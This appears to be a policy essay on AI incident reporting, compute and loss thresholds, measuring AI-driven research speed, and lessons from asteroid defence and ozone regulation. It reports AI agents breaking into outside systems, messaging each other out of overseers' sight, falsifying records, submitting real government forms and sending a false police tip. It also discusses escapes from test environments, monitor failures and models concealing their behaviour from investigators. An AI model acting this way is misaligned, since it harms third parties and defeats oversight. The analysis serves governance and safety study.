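METR left larger questions unanswered because OpenAI had agreed to a narrower investigation, covering June 26 to July 13. That period excluded most of the earlier warning signs and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated and responded. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

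METR believes it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, apparently as small experiments. The investigators found no sign that an agent had hidden anything important this way, but could not rule it out.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to describe other agents' deception too charitably. The investigators never caught it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. The larger an AI incident is, the more its investigators may have to rely on the kind of system they are investigating.

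OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI took out nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigators admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry.

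METR acknowledges that a full investigation would take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

### Twenty visa applications

After the break-in, other companies examined their own tests more closely. Anthropic found that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. It had told the models they were in a closed simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. Meta also disclosed incidents.

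*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The government processed none of them, and Anthropic has since changed how it runs its tests.

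The applications did little harm and would not have triggered a report under SB 53. But a model that can't tell a practice form from a real one could do much more damage with a payment system or a prescription. Three months passed between the first application and the rest, which was probably long enough to fix the test if someone had noticed the problem in May.

Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay, most of which came before the discovery. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, however short, doesn't shorten that part of the delay, and it could give a company a reason not to look very hard. To get incidents discovered sooner, a regulator would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

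### More reports do not always mean more danger

These disclosures made AI incidents look much more common in the second half of 2026. Some of the increase may be real, since the models were becoming more capable. But the companies found some of the older cases only because they had started looking.

The number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often it goes wrong, and how likely someone is to notice and report a failure. Suppose that in one year agents carry out 100 million tasks, 2 in every million go wrong, and 10% of the failures are reported, making 200 failures and 20 reports. The next year agents carry out 300 million tasks, 1 in every million goes wrong, and 20% of the failures are reported, making 300 failures and 60 reports. Reports have tripled and total failures have risen by half, but each task is half as likely to go wrong, so an official could honestly describe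 AI as getting either safer or more dangerous.

Public-health agencies face a similar problem because they never learn of every infection. They often decide instead which phase an outbreak has reached. Abraham and colleagues adapted this approach to AI, with six phases for each type of harm:

1. Nobody has evidence that it has happened.
2. It happens rarely.
3. It is growing faster than use of the technology, without effective controls.
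4. It is persistently common, and controls have not reduced it much.
5. It is still common, but controls have made it less frequent or less severe.
6. It is rare because controls work.

A government could, for example, set up early monitoring for a rare harm and require reports and audits for one that is spreading.

To identify the phase, the researchers adjusted incident counts for late reports, how widely people used the technology, and media attention. They then used statistical methods to look for lasting changes.

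The approach was tested on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and publish how far the cars have driven. The AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage, was a poor substitute for these official reports. From 2019 to early 2025, the correlation between its monthly totals and official collisions was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The two sources put cars in the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although there was at least one official collision every month.

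Incident counts are also hard to interpret without mileage. Over the four years with mileage data, the number of incidents in the news database stayed roughly flat while incidents per mile seemed to fall, though the drop may have been due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical methods can't determine the phase from news reports alone, but that experts can if they also know how people are using the technology. By reading the individual reports, they identified important changes, such as when the company Cruise started and stopped operating driverless cars in California. This is a weak test, because they had also seen the official collision data. A better test would give the news reports to experts who had never seen that data.

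They also studied deepfakes, which have no official record to check against, using the popularity of deepfake software on a code-sharing site as a rough measure of use. By this measure, the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged, and stayed high until the data ended 43 months later. The date is uncertain because the software's popularity may not reflect how often people use it to deceive.

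The two cases also differed in what people could do with a warning. After one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber stopped all its self-driving tests, and regulators knew which other companies to call. Nobody could recall deepfake software that people had copied thousands of times. Open-weight models pose a similar problem, because an incident report may reveal the danger clearly but reach nobody who can withdraw the model.

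### Fixing the reporting system

In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, Zaheed Kara recommends that policymakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to identify who is responsible for an AI agent
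- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out "safe harbour" arrangements that encourage early, candid reports
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the whole industry learns from them

The first two would probably have brought the Hugging Face break-in within California's law. Better identification could have shortened the week when Hugging Face knew AI agents had attacked it but OpenAI did not know whose they were. The demand for independent investigations goes further than EU law, which does not require them.

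A safe harbour would protect companies from some of the legal consequences of what they report. Hoefer explains that companies might want one because a candid report records what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which someone suing the company would want to know. But Casper and colleagues count on this legal exposure to make companies more careful. A broad safe harbour would therefore encourage companies to report incidents while weakening one of their reasons to prevent them. A narrower one could stop courts from using the report itself but let plaintiffs prove the same facts with other evidence.

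A more basic gap, which Sidhu and colleagues point out, is that nobody has agreed when one incident ends and another begins. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. The visa applications could count as 20 incidents, two episodes, or one faulty test. A regulator comparing companies could get very different rankings depending on the counting rule it chose.

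Developers use automatic monitors to detect incidents, but a study of generative AI cloud services found that people, not monitors, had reported 38% of incidents. More sensitive monitors would catch more incidents but also produce more false alarms for staff to check. Some databases classify incidents by cause and others by harm. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety can be useful, whereas conflicting legal definitions leave companies with conflicting duties. They propose common monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting form.

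Open-weight models are harder to cover with incident reporting because the developer can't see how people use its model after downloading it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes extending reporting to the businesses that build and run products with these models. The paper cites a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the first report would probably come from a victim.

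An office that receives more incident reports than it can read may miss an important one. If agents carry out ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 breaks a minor rule, a duty to report every breach would produce 36,500 reports a year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats how to sort incident information as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

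### Can near misses warn of a first catastrophe?

A first AI catastrophe would have no earlier ones to learn from, and a clean record is weak reassurance. If the chance of a catastrophe were 26% every year, there would be about a 5% chance of ten years without one. This assumes that the risk stays the same, but AI keeps becoming more capable.

Supporters of near-miss reporting argue that a catastrophe usually requires several failures, and that some of these will happen on their own first. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience lists early warning of larger harms among the main purposes of incident reporting. Voluntary US guidance from October 2026 recommends that developers share near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting them.

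Suppose an agent tries to break out of its test environment in 1 of every 100 runs and succeeds in 1 of every 100 attempts, and monitors miss 1 of every 100 escapes, with disastrous results. In 100,000 runs there will be about 1,000 attempts and 10 escapes, but on average only 0.1 disasters. A register of disasters alone will probably be empty, but if it also includes near misses, engineers can see how often agents try to break out and how often they succeed, and work to reduce both rates.

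The register will provide much less evidence about the last safeguard. If monitors have caught all ten escapes, their true failure rate could be 1%, but ten successes in a row would not be very surprising even if it were 20%. If people assumed 1% and the true rate were 20%, disasters would be 20 times as likely as they thought. Near misses are best at revealing safeguards that fail often, while the last safeguard may have faced very few real trials.

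At Hugging Face, several safeguards failed together. The company's response helped limit the harm, as did the fact that the agents seemed to pursue little more than a good test score. Nobody knows how far to rely on the agents' aims being so limited, because METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

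Near-miss reports are also less useful when an AI is good at deceiving people. A successful deception may look like normal behaviour, so the reports may capture only clumsy attempts. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. As models get better at concealment, the number of reported near misses could fall while the danger grows.

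Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had weeks of warning signs from its own models and carried on testing. If it had been required to report these near misses, an official with no test schedule to keep would have seen the evidence and might have asked OpenAI to stop. But that official would have needed to recognise that agents leaving each other messages in May could lead to an attack on another company in July, and would have needed the authority to halt the tests. SB 53 requires a report to California but doesn't give the state that authority.

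## What compute tracking can and cannot show

Compute tracking can start before there is a model to test or an incident to report, because a developer has to gather chips before it can train a frontier model. For several years, the size of a training run was also a fair guide to how capable the model would be. It is now a much poorer guide, but governments can still track chips to see who is able to build large AI systems.

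### Why regulators chose training compute

A developer can calculate the compute for a training run in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed the developer expects to achieve, and the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and it expects to achieve 40% of that speed. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The company needs these figures anyway to reserve hardware and electricity, so it can report the run before it begins.

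Few companies could afford a training run large enough to trigger a reporting rule, so the rule would burden few companies. More compute also tended to produce better models. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, a period in which the models improved greatly. A compute threshold could therefore identify the strongest models, but it could not show what they were able to do.

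| Rule | Threshold | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 operations | Tell the federal government about training plans, security and safety test results |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents |

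The European threshold is the most flexible. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models to the list or change the threshold without a new law.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to require quarterly reporting under the executive order. Companies would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which is the full speed of the 100,000 chips in the example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never completed the rule. According to Winter and Bullock, the rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The government saved companies very little work by dropping it, and lost a regular source of information about training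 runs and large clusters.

### Why the threshold means less than it did

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that these included models that advanced the frontier, that many were well under 10^26, and that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

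If so, some of the world's most capable models may not count as frontier models in California. Anthropic would not have to publish the report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model, though it would still have its other duties under the law if it had ever trained a model above the threshold. This depends largely on what compute the company counted, because the law includes compute used for fine-tuning and for any earlier model that the developer built on. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change it.

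Unless companies have to report their training compute, it is much less visible than supporters of compute tracking tend to assume. Outsiders can see a data centre, but they have to guess how much of it a company used for one model and for how long.

The change comes mainly from developers learning to do more with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The last column assumes the same chips as before and 100 days of training.

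| Start of training | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | about 29,000 |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 4,800 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 800 |

The compute needed to train the model would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. If the same rate has held since the executive order of October 2023, a run of 10^26 operations now produces a model that would have taken about 2 × 10^28 operations then. The true rate could be quite different, since the estimates Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

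Updating a compute threshold is hard because a single number can't serve two different goals. To catch every model that reaches a known level of danger, a regulator would have to lower the threshold about sixfold a year, and would soon be supervising universities and small start-ups. To catch only the most advanced models, whose dangers nobody has seen before, it might have to raise the threshold as developers spend more.

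A government could instead regulate companies by size, as SB 53 partly does by reserving some duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That avoids the problem that more efficient training reduces the compute a model needs, but it could miss a new company with a good idea and little revenue.

Training compute can help a regulator decide which models to test first. A model that took 10^26 operations to train is almost certainly worth testing, but a model below that threshold is not necessarily safe.

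### What governments can learn from chips and data centres

Tracking hardware does show who is able to train or run large systems. This information is still useful when algorithms improve, because if everyone can do six times as much with a chip, the company with the most chips can still run the most experiments and the most copies of its models. Large clusters are also hard to hide. The 100,000 chips in the example would draw roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling, and their owner would also need a very large building and a supplier willing to sell it the chips.

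However, a government that watched only the famous AI companies would miss much of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Their share may grow considerably in the next few years, which would make it easier to track most of the world's AI compute by watching a few companies.

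Hardware tracking also reveals little about what the chips are doing. Companies use many of the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. If the sixfold rate continues, a company with a million chips could in two years repeat today's run of 10^26 operations with 0.08% of them. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips the company owned would have no reason to notice. So a government can use a chip register to find the companies it should ask about frontier training, but not to show that nobody is training a model as dangerous as today's.

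The register may not cover developers who rent chips instead of owning them, and some proposals would close this gap. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to people who use American chips over the internet. A cloud provider is well placed to notice a customer who rents 29,000 chips for 100 days, but is less likely to notice one who rents 800 or who splits the work between several companies under different names.

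Compute tracking can also miss smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed that exported AI chips have a way to verify their location. A chip can do this by replying to a coded message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

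The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it in another machine nearby. It also can't locate a chip that never answers, though that silence could prompt an inspection. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, has built optional location software but opposes building in remote "kill switches", arguing that hackers could exploit them. A location check is much less intrusive than a kill switch because it only shows the authorities where the chip is. They would still need another way to learn what its owner was doing with it.

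### Measuring how well a model predicts text

If better algorithms are the reason compute has become misleading, a regulator might prefer to measure what developers achieve with it. Pachocki's proposal in November to base limits partly on perplexity relies on such a measure. Before a model learns to answer questions, its developer trains it to predict text, a stage called pretraining. To measure its success, the developer gives it text it has not seen and records the probability it assigns to each next fragment, x, of a word. The average error, or loss, over N fragments is

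L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Perplexity is e^L. If a model always gave the correct fragment a probability of 50%, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were repeatedly guessing between two equally likely fragments.

Loss is useful as an early warning because developers can measure it before they finish training a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also captures improvements in algorithms, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

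OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The same figures show that loss can leave out much of a model's improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

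### Kaplan's three objections to loss

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, reproduces the figures. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
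|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, by a margin equal to more than a year's progress at the earlier rate, but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

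His second objection is that a company could raise its model's loss without making the model weaker, and so easily avoid a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch a trick this obvious but might struggle with subtler ones, or with an honest change of training method that happened to raise the loss.

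The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that ignore people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

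The last two objections apply mainly when loss is used as a limit, because a company that only has to report its loss has less reason to distort it or to change how it trains its models. The first objection applies to reporting too, because a government watching loss alone would have missed the rise of reasoning models such as o1 and o3. Pachocki proposed using "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than it may seem. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

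Companies also measure loss on different texts, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss is falling but not the losses themselves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. Interpreting a given loss would be harder. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Someone who sees loss falling quickly can ask for a delay or more testing, but does not know which specific remedy to prepare.

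Even so, the public learned something from the published curves that it would not otherwise have known. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above the best model available to customers. A government that tracked only released models would have seen this progress later and underestimated it.

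### Measuring how much research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing three other measures: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute among uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes them.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. Such rapid growth is worth knowing about even if the exact figure is wrong. It could be wrong because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the line between helping and leading is a matter of judgement.

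Compute allocation is easier to check. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (according to Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An evaluator can compare a company's compute figures with its electricity use and cluster records. If a company promised to move half its research compute to safety, an evaluator could check whether it had done so. It would be harder to check whether the research labelled as safety was really making models more capable.

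Oversight of agents is the most directly useful of the three for a government worried about incidents like the one at Hugging Face. If people could stop 90% of agents' actions last year and only 60% this year, the company knows what to fix. But a company can only measure its oversight of the agents it knows about, and OpenAI's agents communicated for weeks on message boards that nobody had authorised.

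Measures of the speed of research vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain. METR is also wary of such polls, because its earlier research found that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work.

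A large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in progress. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56, of the original time, so research is only about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers then spend most of their time on work that AI has not sped up, such as deciding what to study.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* concludes that no single measure is good enough, but that several can make up for one another's weaknesses. It suggests also tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to equipment rather than people. For example, if a company kept hiring researchers but they spent less and less time on experiments, AI might be taking over that work.

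### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the speed of AI research. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves.

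METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

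These figures show how hard it is to tie a tripwire to the speed of research. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in AI progress falls well inside the confidence interval. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Someone who preferred the 1.4 figure could reasonably disagree, but both should probably expect less lead time than before. A danger that seemed two years away would arrive in about 17 months at 1.4 times the old speed, and in 12 months at twice the speed.

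METR staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though they were very unsure of this. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in the compute used to train models as the cause. A regulator who watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs would therefore have missed the acceleration.

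The acceleration may be smaller on tasks that a computer can't grade. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make recent progress look faster than it was. But it found no shortage of compute or data that was about to slow Anthropic down.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The worry is reasonable, since the best evidence that a company has found a faster way to do research may also show competitors how to do the same. But withholding the evidence was also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests giving the most sensitive measurements only to governments or outside auditors, so that someone outside the company could judge the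 danger while the secrets stayed protected.

METR's access to Anthropic's private risk report shows what an outside reader can learn. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded it. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public learned of this in November, and Anthropic's models had by then spent almost three more months helping to build their successors.

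## Fields in which detection came before a remedy

Governments and AI companies have only a few years' experience of acting on warnings about AI. Astronomers, atmospheric chemists and doctors have decades of experience with other dangers, some of which they detected before anyone had a tested remedy. The results have ranged from a very successful environmental treaty to thousands of needless operations.

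### Asteroids and the danger of being able to move them

In the early 1990s astronomers knew of about 200 asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and nobody had ever deflected one. A NASA-led team proposed a $300 million survey called Spaceguard. Within 30 years, its six telescopes would find more than 95% of the threatening objects at least a kilometre across.

*Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, by the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994), accepts the asteroid survey as reasonable but opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids until one is found on course to hit Earth. It estimates the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next century at about 1 in 5,000. It argues that waiting would lose almost nothing, because a survey would probably give decades of warning and engineers would have cheaper and safer methods by then.

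Developing deflection technology early could also be dangerous, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can push another one towards it. Among the 100 or so large asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough to be used this way. But about 2,000 were thought to exist, and if the survey found nearly all of them, an attacker would have a suitable one about every five years. The survey would therefore make misuse easier.

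A chance of 1 in 5,000 per century is about 1 in 500,000 per year. If having deflection technology ready raised the yearly risk of a man-made impact by more than that, it would make people less safe even if it stopped every natural impact. The break-even point is actually lower, because people could stop most natural impacts with technology they developed after a warning. An early start helps mainly against comets from the outer solar system, which astronomers may detect only months before impact. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up a quarter of the serious hazard, which would put the break-even point at about 1 in 2 million per year.

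Nobody can measure such a small risk of misuse, so the conclusion depends on judgement. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disagrees with Sagan about how serious the danger is. A government with nuclear weapons and large rockets could kill a great many people without waiting years for an asteroid.

NASA began its part of Spaceguard in 1998, aiming to find over 90% of near-Earth objects larger than one kilometre by the end of 2008. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reported that NASA was close to that goal by 2009, and Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) reported that it had found 95% of these objects by 2014.

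In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder goal of finding 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) estimates that astronomers had found 24% of these objects by September 2014 and still only 45% by April 2025. At that pace they would reach 90% in about 2047.

NASA is building a space telescope to speed up the search for near-Earth objects, but a lack of money delayed it. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. In May 2025, NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant. Even a popular detection programme with a legal deadline can lack money and staff for years.

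NASA tested a remedy 24 years after it set its first detection goal. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. NASA had defined success as changing the orbital period by at least 73 seconds, and the crash shortened it by 32 minutes. The test carried little risk of sending anything towards Earth, and it needed no nuclear weapons. Sagan and Ostro had advised waiting until a threatening asteroid was found. NASA did not wait, but it chose a version of the technology that would be harder to misuse.

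A European spacecraft has since reached Dimorphos and found that the crash turned one entire side into a flattened crater, according to ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* (2026). A denser asteroid might respond quite differently, so the remedy is only partly proven.

So far the survey has been most useful for ruling out danger. Astronomers know of no asteroid larger than 140 metres with a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years. When an asteroid looks threatening, they can usually determine whether it will hit by observing it for longer. In January 2025 the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, the level at which NASA must notify the rest of the government. By the end of February, further observations had reduced the estimate to a negligible level.

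AI evaluators rarely get such a clear answer, and METR's investigation inside Anthropic did not produce one. Asteroids also don't become more dangerous while astronomers wait for a telescope.

The closest parallel with AI is that the remedy could be misused. Winter and Bullock leave broad emergency powers out of their plan for a similar reason. But Sagan and Ostro could expect decades of warning in which to develop deflection technology, while a government that postpones the power to stop a dangerous AI project may have only months of warning.

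### Ozone, where some mitigation came first

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were rising into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed the predicted loss of ozone.

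Some governments acted while the harm from CFCs was still a hypothesis. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and a few other countries, including Sweden and Canada, also restricted them. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or hand pumps at little expense. Refrigeration and foam had no equally convenient substitute, and those uses continued. Governments thus adopted the cheap remedy and postponed the expensive one, roughly as Karnofsky recommends for AI.

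The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s, originally to improve weather forecasts and study how air circulates. By the early 1980s the measurements seemed so uneventful that managers considered stopping them. Then three of the Survey's scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, noticed that ozone was falling sharply each spring, and they published the discovery in May 1985. Satellite data later confirmed that the lowest spring values over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% between 1975 and 1984, whereas models had predicted a loss of only a few per cent.

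Shanklin told UKRI's *Meet the scientist who discovered the hole in the ozone layer* that the continuous record gave his team an advantage, because without one scientists can't tell a lasting change from a one-off event. Researchers had mostly expected ozone loss elsewhere, so a programme that measured only the predicted danger might have missed it. AI testers have no comparable record because they have to replace their tests every year or two as models become too capable for them.

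NASA's satellites were also measuring ozone. According to RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, NASA's software marked any value below 180 units as suspect, since nobody had seen a value under 200 before 1983. This account is more complicated than the popular story that the software threw away the low readings. In 1984 NASA's staff noticed a large increase in suspect readings and compared them with the only public, up-to-date ground measurements from Antarctica, which came from the South Pole. Those measurements showed a normal value of about 300, but the South Pole team later found that it had read the wrong channels on its instrument.

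Although NASA's software had flagged the low ozone readings, a bad reference measurement and poor communication delayed its staff. By December 1984 they trusted the data enough to submit a summary to a conference the following August, but the British team published first. OpenAI's staff likewise failed at first to connect an alert in their own systems with the attack on Hugging Face.

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone and 28 months after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole was published. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999. Some scientists still thought that air movements or the solar cycle might explain the hole. The research flights that provided decisive evidence that CFCs were responsible were under way over Antarctica on the day of the signing.

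The treaty also required experts to reassess its limits at least every four years, and allowed countries to tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. They did so repeatedly, and rich countries stopped nearly all production of CFCs by 1996. Even so, CFCs last so long in the air that scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer will not recover until about 2066.

Substitutes for CFCs were very important to the Montreal Protocol, but most were not ready when countries signed it. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986. The prospect of substitutes made a treaty easier to accept, and the treaty gave companies a market for them. This supports committing to a limit before the remedy is finished, provided engineers have a good idea of what it will be.

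Chemists already knew which kinds of molecule to try as replacements for CFCs, while AI researchers have no similar list of ways to build a frontier model that is just as useful and reliably safe. CFC producers could also sell the replacement, and most customers hardly noticed the change, but an AI company that halts a model has nothing equivalent to sell. Regulators know whom to approach in both industries, because a few companies made most CFCs and a few train frontier models.

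### Screening for diseases, with and without a treatment

In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten criteria by James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner for deciding when to screen apparently healthy people for a disease. One is that the disease should have an accepted treatment. Others require doctors to understand how the disease develops and to agree on whom to treat. HealthKnowledge, a British public health teaching site, reproduces the list.

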